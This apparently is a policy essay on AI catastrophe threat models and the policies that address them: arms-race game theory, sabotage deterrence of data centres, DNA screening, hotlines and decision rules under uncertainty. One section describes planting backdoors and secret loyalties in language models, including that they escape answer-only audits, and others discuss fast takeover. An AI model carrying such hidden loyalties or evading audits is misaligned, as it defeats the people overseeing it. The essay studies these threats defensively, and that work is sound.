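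The United States could lose its democracy even if it won a race to build advanced AI. Supporters of a race often say it would protect democracy, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia. But whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies.

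The last premise is that rivals can't agree to hold back. If racing were each country's best choice whatever the other did, they would be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, and any agreement would be fragile. Katzke and Futerman think the countries are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

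| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

(If one reads the table in their paper in the usual order, the 2 goes to the country that holds back, but their explanation requires the reverse.)

If p is the probability that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work.

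In another of their examples, which requires much more trust, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would be as bad as losing control. The United States should then race unless it can become at least 90 per cent confident that China won't build it. If racing also carried a 30 per cent risk of war or dictatorship, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. The countries face a trust dilemma in all these cases, but how good the inspections must be depends on risks that Katzke and Futerman don't estimate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

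### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country control over the others. Such a project endangers its rivals if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone if it loses control. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the model, or hack the training process so that the finished system performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would offer some protection, though insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction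 would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

On this account, countries don't need a treaty to stop a race, because each can expect the others to wreck its project. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommend that governments make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary AI services.

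The main criticism of this theory is that a threat of sabotage is less credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A country retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project while the project still looks like a normal business. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that appears harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have evidence of it. An attack would become more likely if AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then it might be too late.

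Secrecy also weakens the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug hasn't learned that its rival is willing to attack, so it will probably try training again.

If this criticism is right, a race is less likely to cause a preventive war than Katzke and Futerman suggest. It is also more likely to continue until someone builds advanced AI, with nothing to stop a careless project from losing control of its system. Still, a government can't safely assume that its rivals would do nothing, because the United States once risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

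### A formal model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much danger comes from competition itself, using n teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

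A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters for winning compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs ε/n. The gain and the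 cost balance when:

s = μ/(en)

A team's choices also depend on what it knows. The formulas below apply when μ is small enough that no team chooses complete safety.

| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin over the next team | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

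When teams know everything and μ is larger than e, the chance of disaster has an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

For example, suppose the United States has a capability of 0.9 and China 0.6, both know these figures, and enmity is 1. The United States leads by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Its score is 0.6, which China could match only by taking no precautions.

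If enmity falls to 0.5, the United States can raise its safety to 0.6, which cuts the risk to 40 per cent. The US score falls to 0.3, so China could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. But China's chance of success would then be slightly less than 30 per cent, and letting the United States win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to China. China therefore has no reason to lower its safety that far.

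With μ at 1, averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in every column. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning everyone else's can make them safer if enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters much more than recklessness. With μ at 4, enmity at 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going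 from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. In the American example with enmity at 1, raising the margin from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the risk from 70 to 40 per cent. But if China spent enough to keep up, the margin would not change. And if the race raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the United States would need to double its margin to keep the risk at 40 per cent.

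A national project might also merge competing companies. If two national teams with enmity of 1 replace five teams with enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 60 to 50 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, but stays at about 67 per cent when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Greater hostility between the remaining teams can therefore cancel the benefit of having fewer of them.

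These percentages aren't forecasts. The model leaves out war, sabotage and theft, and it treats safety only as something that slows a team down. In reality, a company may also need its AI to be reliable to sell it. The model is most useful for checking whether a proposal increases or reduces enmity or the number of competitors.

### What a race does to each pathway

A government-funded race helps most against armed AI rivalry between states. If a hostile state is close to gaining decisive weapons, more money and chips for domestic developers could keep it from getting them first, especially alongside export controls. The benefit depends on keeping the lead secure and turning it into working, deployed defences, such as systems that protect cities from drones.

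If the threat is a fast AI takeover, a government-funded race is harmful unless it replaces a more reckless one. It makes the dangerous system arrive sooner and draws researchers away from safety. Suppose a system built on its normal schedule would have a 20 per cent risk of escaping control, and safety research halves that risk each year. Finishing the system a year early would raise the risk to 40 per cent. This is one reason MIRI's team rated a US national project so poorly.

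A race would raise the risk of great-power war even if nobody attacked a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. Taiwan adds to the risk, because China claims the island, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

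A government-funded race would gather AI, chips and secret information in one project, which would make it easier to seize power. This concentration could reduce misuse if the government kept the best models away from the public. A race would not slow gradual disempowerment and would probably speed it up, because governments would push institutions to adopt AI before their rivals did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if armed AI rivalry is a real threat, raise it by 10 points if a fast takeover is, and add 2 points of war risk regardless. The race is then worthwhile only for someone whose credence in armed AI rivalry is more than 20 percentage points higher than their credence in a fast takeover. Someone who puts rivalry at 60 per cent and takeover at 30 per cent should support the race, but someone at 40 and 30 per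 cent should oppose it, so believing in a hostile rival isn't enough to justify racing.

### Design choices that would change the judgement

The most important choice is what the programme builds. A government could pay for secure software, protection against drones and faster vaccine production without trying to build superintelligence. This would help against armed AI rivalry and misuse while adding much less risk of a fast takeover. But a defence such as a perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival might treat it as preparation for war. Genesis, with its power grids and nuclear plants, is closer to a defensive programme than to a Manhattan Project, although the Pentagon's share of it could change that.

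Sharing the benefits would lower enmity, because a country would lose less if its rival won. In the two-country example, halving enmity improved safety as much as doubling the American lead. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody could force it to comply. The promise would be more convincing if sharing started early, for instance with medicines and access to civilian AI, than if it depended on what the winner did afterwards.

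Joint safety research would make whichever country builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Rendall and colleagues think this research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. The two sides would have to choose research that wouldn't also make their AI more powerful.

An inspection could show whether a rival is complying without revealing how capable it is. Each side in a trust dilemma needs to know whether the other is complying, but in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about a rival's capability increases the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the centre is building a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman recommend keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could check one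 without learning about the other.

Oversight matters most for preventing a seizure of power. Congress, the courts and independent safety staff would need enough access to stop the project, and no single official should be able to command its AI. Oversight would slow the work and give spies more people to approach, so a government that expected to win by only a few weeks would be tempted to drop it. A project with a large lead could keep oversight and still stay ahead, but it would need a binding rule, set before the race began, on how much of that lead to use for safety.

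## Cheap measures that help against only one threat

A pause or a national AI project is so costly that adopting one for the wrong threat would be a serious mistake. Other measures cost so little that a government would lose little by choosing wrongly, and the rule from the LessWrong thread is to adopt them even if each helps on only one pathway. Most pathways have at least one candidate, but some candidates look cheap only because nobody has counted their full cost.

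### Misuse: screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs its genetic sequence, which is often online, and DNA with that sequence, which companies make to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order or report the customer.

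*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), explains why DNA is a good place to intervene. Scientists first built a poliovirus genome in 2002, for $300,000. The same material would now cost less than $1,000, but only about 200 companies make DNA as long as a gene. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 other points where someone could block an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

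Free software can check the sequences. Checking customers takes more work, but one study that IFP cites found that AI cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. Orders typically cost $70 to $210. According to the guide, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on securing DNA synthesis.

The cost to society is larger than the price of a check, because screening also delays some legitimate research. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) puts the benefit of mandatory screening at €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every €1 spent. That implies a cost of somewhat less than €1 billion a year, about 0.005 per cent of the EU's output. If screening lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would break even at a credence of about 5 per cent in the misuse threat model. The benefit depends on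 how often attacks would otherwise happen, which nobody knows well. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, commissioned the study and employs the people who wrote the IFP guide.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA). The policy also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in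 October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, but two bills in Congress would close that gap.

Britain has only guidance on screening. The UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), commits ministers to deciding within a year whether to make that guidance law. The European Commission included screening in a proposed Biotech Act. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

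Screening could also hinder an AI that tried to buy the parts of a pathogen, but it would not stop one that had another way to attack. It would hardly affect a state that makes its own DNA, and it does not affect who controls an army or whether people keep their jobs.

### Seizure of power: hidden loyalties and rules on giving orders

AI companies put a lot of work into making models refuse dangerous requests. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that this work protects against outsiders. Training a model to refuse, or removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, can stop a terrorist who uses it as a customer. Neither stops the head of the company, who can train another version, or a government that takes the model over. Better computer security stops thieves, but Shlegeris agrees with a commenter that the greater danger comes from people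 who are allowed to use the system. Shlegeris also worries that companies will present their work against terrorists as a solution to misuse by the people who control the model as well.

One commenter objected that refusals could still get in a chief executive's way. The executive would need a version without refusals, and the company could make that version hard to obtain. For example, it could require approval from two people who don't report to each other, and record every instruction. This would help only if the executive couldn't quietly change the rule, so somebody outside the company would need to see the records. Another commenter noted that these measures would not restrain a government that seized the company.

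A plotter might also avoid giving suspicious orders by building the disloyalty into the model beforehand. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, from a *secret loyalty*, which makes it advance someone's interests whenever it can. They think current models aren't capable enough for sophisticated secret loyalties, but backdoors are already feasible. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

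*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models, and that tests based only on a model's answers don't detect them. It also mentions a publicly available model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Auditors can look for a planted loyalty in the model's behaviour, its internal workings or the records of its training. To practise, they need models whose hidden behaviour somebody already knows. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, the auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only ask it questions failed. Sheshadri,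 Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built 56 practice models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to particular countries.

In the United States, the government bodies able to run such audits all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to set up its own audit team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. That office had about 140 staff and cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995, or just under $50 million in today's money. A small audit team would cost less. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each.

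No such team exists yet. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary security standards, government tests that try to poison models, and three programme managers at federal research agencies. None of these would require a company to undergo an audit.

Some of these checks would do little against a fast takeover. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* explains that a person who tampers with a model must get into the developer's systems, where access controls can stop them and logs can record their actions. If ordinary training produces a misaligned model by accident, there is no intruder to find. Examining the model itself is more useful against both threats. But neither kind of check would restrain a leader whose AI was openly obedient, so the rules on giving orders are also necessary.

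### Gradual disempowerment: measuring human influence and enhancing people

Ben's catastrophe can happen while people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence so that people notice its loss in time. An obvious first measure is labour's share of national income, which shows how much the economy still pays people for work. Statistical agencies already publish it, but it falls only after employers have replaced people, and it doesn't measure who makes decisions.

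A government could also record how often officials overrule AI recommendations. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean either that the advice is good or that officials have stopped reading it. A better test would be to insert deliberate errors into the recommendations and count how many the officials catch. A ministry could try working without AI for a week, much as hospitals practise for power cuts.

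These measures would be cheap. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks jobs, pay and prices nationwide, costs about $700 million a year, and a few extra surveys and tests would need only a small part of that. The agencies concerned would mostly just have to decide to add them. But the measures can only warn people. If nobody had agreed beforehand what to do when a ministry failed its test, the ministry could publish the result and carry on. Institutions might also learn to pass the test without keeping any real control, as Christiano described with police statistics.

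None of this would help against a sudden attack. Such measurements might reveal that a small group was gaining control of a ministry's AI, but they could also miss this, because they track whether people in general matter to an institution, and a plotter could leave most officials in their jobs until the day of the takeover.

The demand in the 2023 thread was instead for faster approval of neural implants and other enhancements. A 2016 law already lets the Food and Drug Administration speed up its work on some devices, but only those that treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A device to help healthy people think faster does not qualify, so Congress would probably have to change the law.

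Changing the law costs little, but approving implants would protect people only if many of them had the surgery. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, giving implants to a tenth of American adults would cost about $1.3 trillion. Companies would first have to invent a device that made healthy people much better at checking an AI's work, and the AI would keep improving in the meantime. Whoever could update the implants would also gain a new kind of power over the people who had them.

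The proposal makes more sense as medical policy than as a response to gradual disempowerment. Faster approval could help paralysed or blind patients now but could also expose some to unsafe devices, and Congress can weigh those effects without considering AI. As a response to disempowerment, the proposal is a long-term bet on research, and most of its costs come after the law has passed.

### War: hotlines and nuclear command

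During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following year. A hotline lets leaders explain that an explosion was an accident, or ask what a troop movement means, before fear leads to an attack. With AI weapons, a leader might need to explain that a drone swarm had malfunctioned. A hotline requires secure equipment, translators and a few people on duty at all hours, a negligible expense for a country with nuclear weapons.

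Setting up a hotline doesn't oblige anyone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments could make an answer more likely by agreeing which incidents require a call and by practising with routine calls.

An agreement on nuclear command would keep AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. The promise was easy to make, since neither country is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

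In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because the system had reported so few missiles. His judgment shows why the human decision matters, but a promise to keep it isn't enough, because an officer with a persuasive AI analysis and a few minutes to respond might approve whatever it recommended. A stronger agreement would also require confirmation from a separate warning system that did not use the same AI.

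Hotlines and command agreements help when both governments would rather avoid a war. They don't slow a hostile state that is building up for an attack, and that state could use the hotline to mislead its victim. They also leave each side's missiles and submarines as exposed as before, so they do more to reduce the danger of a misunderstanding than to reduce the pressure to strike first.

### Fast takeover: preparing to halt training

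Anna wants governments to stop a dangerous training run before the AI can resist. Such an order would be useless if nobody knew where the run was, had the authority to end it or knew how to end it safely. Officials could prepare by keeping a list of the largest data centres, naming the person who may give the order and rehearsing it with the operators. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists about 400 research questions, including how governments should respond to an AI emergency and which computers they would have to watch after a halt began. Nobody yet has good answers to these, so much of the early work is for researchers and lawyers.

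Marsh's proposal to train a few thousand installers and auditors gives a rough idea of what a larger programme would cost. If each person cost $200,000 a year including overheads, 3,000 people would cost $600 million a year, or about 0.002 per cent of American output. The legal authority is still missing because the SAFE AI Act is only a draft.

A halt would also come too late if a takeover could begin within hours of the first warning and officials needed a week to find the right data centre. Switching off a training run wouldn't remove copies of the model that had already escaped. The preparation therefore helps mainly when somebody notices the danger during training.

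MIRI's team expects the same infrastructure to help against terrorism, but most attackers would find it easier to download a model than to train one on a large cluster. A halt on training, like a cap or a pause, would do little about gradual disempowerment. The power to switch off other people's AI could even help someone seize control by disabling rivals' systems while the government's own kept running.

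### Four tests of cheapness

All these measures are cheap, except a programme to install implants. But even a cheap measure may not be worth adopting if it uses up political attention, displaces a better measure, creates powers that later grow, or makes people think they are safer than they are.

The enhancement proposal does badly on attention and displacement because Congress could spend a session arguing about brain implants and never discuss how people will live without wages. Preparing to halt training raises the most serious worry about power. A loyalty audit that relied only on a model's answers would give false assurance, and a clean result might persuade officials to trust the model with more important work. Hotlines raise fewer concerns because they give nobody new authority and few politicians oppose them, but a government might rely on one instead of protecting its retaliatory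 forces.

DNA screening is the best measure to test in detail, because it has the best evidence on costs and a new policy to examine.

**Political attention.** *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes unusually broad support for screening, from both American parties and from the industry. Screening therefore needs less persuasion than a treaty or a pause. Even so, the White House published its screening policy 15 months after its own deadline, and Congress has not yet passed either bill. A screening law still needs some political attention, but it would be hard to find an AI-related law that needs less.

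**Displacement.** *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the American policy, includes comments from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. She calls screening only one of many tools and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Screening takes little money from those budgets because suppliers and their customers pay most of the cost, but it may take scarce staff. The policy assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards and test screening systems, though Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will come. NIST also houses the government's centre for testing AI models. If it had to staff the screening work from its existing budget, that work could displace other work that helps against several threats. Congress could prevent this by paying for the new duties.

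The powers created for DNA screening could grow. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders to the authorities. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that terrorist attacks with dynamite led the FBI to expand its surveillance, but it still recommends better DNA screening. IFP already wants similar controls on collections of live pathogens and on laboratories that run experiments for customers. It also favours a single credential that scientists could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. That would save them repeated checks, but whoever issued the credential could shut a scientist out of much of modern biology. A law could limit this power by restricting what officials may do with the records and giving scientists a right of appeal.

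Large suppliers might also shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors, which Hopkins calls regulatory capture. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform rules would do the opposite, because free software keeps costs down for small companies and because careful suppliers would no longer lose business to careless ones.

The previous American framework, from 2024, gave false assurance because it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. Independent testers later found that some suppliers who claimed to screen did it badly. The IFP guide describes having a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office without being asked any questions. The new policy improves on this by requiring NIST to test the systems, but it leaves other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Science that an attacker could order many pieces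 shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together. Gronvall adds that the rule does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

Partial coverage is the larger problem. Suppose an attacker can't tell which suppliers screen and chooses one at random. Screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and the police stop half the attackers it catches. The rest try again until they succeed or the police stop them.

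| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves little, while going from 50 to 80 per cent achieves a lot. The IFP guide has a more detailed model with the same general shape, and sets a target of more than 80 per cent. The United States, China and the EU together have about 69 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA, so even mandates in all three would fall short unless suppliers elsewhere also screened. Some might do so to sell to American researchers, and the guide mentions a German supplier that improved its screening for this reason.

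The table also assumes that attackers can't identify the suppliers that don't screen. If they can, they will get the DNA at any level of coverage below 100 per cent. The guide therefore warns against publishing a list of suppliers that screen. But the American policy requires researchers to buy from certified suppliers, so researchers must be able to find out which ones are certified, and attackers probably can too. Attackers could then look for a company that serves only private customers and has no certificate.

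A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this problem within the United States, because a missing certificate would no longer identify a supplier that could legally skip the checks. RAND estimates that a European rule tied to public funding would bring €1.1 billion in benefits a year, less than a quarter of the benefits of a universal rule. Screening is still cheap after all four tests, but the American version needs wider coverage before anyone relies on it to stop a determined attacker.

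## Choosing policies when the probabilities are disputed

Even DNA screening has a break-even credence of about 5 per cent on the earlier assumptions, so somebody still has to judge how likely the misuse threat is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on the estimate.

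### The dispute over probability estimates

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past events. Car insurers, for example, count accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city, a group that statisticians call a *reference class*. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. People have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can learn little from either about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

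A precise model can replace past cases as the basis for a probability estimate. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but scientists can work out how rare large impacts are from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no comparable model exists for technological progress and government, which leaves only personal judgement.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried, mostly without success, to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median among "superforecasters", who specialise in forecasting rather than AI, was 0.38 per cent.

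A forecaster's good record on other questions would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is otherwise equally good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different events, a standard score would need around 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores alike and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but no forecaster is likely to make that many.

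Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is wrong for a government to limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A company barred from releasing an open model should be given a better justification than someone's guess about the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the effects of policies are uncertain too, and that sometimes it isn't even clear whether a policy would help or harm. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed effect can then give an answer that looks precise but is misleading.

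The best reply is that a policy decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. The hypothetical cap on training runs in the section on computing power broke even at a credence of about 19 per cent, so a government that rejects the cap as too costly is acting as if the threat model is less likely than that. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can give a probability without being confident in it. "Unlikely" could mean 5 or 25 per cent, and someone deciding what to do needs to know which.

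This reply shows that officials have to make a judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement more accurate. Some decisions don't need much accuracy, though. Suppose all the extinction risk in the tournament came from a fast takeover, with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if that threat model is real. The median expert's estimate then implies a credence of 15 per cent in the threat model, and the median superforecaster's implies about 2 per cent. Both forecasters should support the hypothetical chip registry that broke even at about 1 per cent, and reject the cap. An expert whose estimate was 12 per cent has a credence of 60 per cent and should support both policies. The forecasts are good enough to settle the argument about the registry, but the experts would still disagree about the cap.

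### Rules that need less agreement

Some decision rules don't use the probabilities of the threat models. The table gives made-up percentage chances that each of three policies would avoid a catastrophe if a given threat model is correct. "Preparation" means reporting rules, safety tests and trained officials, without a pause or a race.

| Policy | Fast takeover | Armed AI rivalry | Gradual disempowerment | Largest regret |
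|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 80 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| Government-funded race | 40 | 85 | 50 | 40 |
| Preparation | 65 | 70 | 65 | 15 |

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every threat model and better under at least one. No policy in the table dominates another. But if doing nothing scored 60 in every column, preparation would dominate it, and people should prefer preparation whichever threat they believed in.

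*Regret* is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available under the same threat model. Under armed AI rivalry, a pause scores 50 and the best policy, a race, scores 85, so the pause has a regret of 35. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparation.

Expected value can give a different answer from minimax regret. If Anna puts 60 per cent on a fast takeover and 20 per cent on each of the others, the pause has an expected score of 70, preparation 66 and the race 51, so she should choose the pause. Someone who puts 60 per cent on armed rivalry and 20 per cent on each of the others should choose the race, which scores 69 against 68 for preparation. These two people would campaign for opposite policies, but under minimax regret both would choose preparation. By their own estimates, Anna would give up four points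 of expected safety and the other person would give up one.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each threat model is, so a far-fetched one can decide the result. Suppose someone adds a fourth column for a spy who steals the secrets that companies report to the government, with scores of 80 for the pause, 70 for the race and 20 for preparation. Preparation's largest regret rises to 60, and the rule now selects the pause, even if hardly anybody thinks the spy is a likely threat. Choosing which threat models to include is therefore a rough judgement of probability.

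A policy is *robust* if it performs acceptably in every scenario considered. If acceptable means a score of at least 60, only preparation is robust, and if it means at least 75, no policy is. Narayanan and Kapoor use a less demanding standard, in which a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if its main assumptions turn out to be false. Policies that meet this standard are also called "no-regret", but the name is misleading. Preparation would be better than doing nothing under every threat model, yet people who chose it would still have reason to regret not pausing if a fast takeover came.

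The objection applies at least partly to all of these rules, because the scores in the table are also probabilities. Dominance relies on them least, since it needs only their order in each column. The rules can help people who disagree about which threat is real, but not people who disagree about whether a policy works.

### Four classes of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for resilience into four classes and call the first three no-regret:

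- **Protecting society's foundations**, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the ability to respond**, through research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Direct measures that help whatever AI becomes**, such as early-warning systems, accident reports, help for defenders who adopt AI, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
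- **Spreading AI and control over it**, through competition, open models, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

The fourth class would help if the danger comes from a few companies or officials having too much power, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend it, as with open models.

They sorted the classes by comparing two futures, one where AI stays a normal technology and one with a superintelligence, so some of the first three classes may have drawbacks on other pathways. For example, helping hospitals and ministries adopt AI for defence could protect them from hackers, but it would also make them more dependent on AI, which matters if the threat is gradual disempowerment. Marsh warns that hiring AI experts could help the executive branch take control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback.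 The "no-regret" label therefore applies only to a particular list of threats, and someone has to recheck it when the list grows.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives an economic reason for resilience. Jackson expects losses from accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so a country that adopts it later but handles accidents better could overtake the leader. For example, if the leader gains 100 units a year and loses 40 to accidents, it keeps 60. A follower that starts two years later but loses only 20 keeps 80 a year, and its total gains match the leader's eight years after the leader started. This argument might persuade a finance minister who dismisses talk of extinction. But Jackson's scenarios lie between great abundance and catastrophe, so the argument doesn't apply to a disaster that nobody survives.

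### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet committing to particular restrictions. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it. They also assume that governments need years to build the institutions for this, and so must start before the need is obvious.

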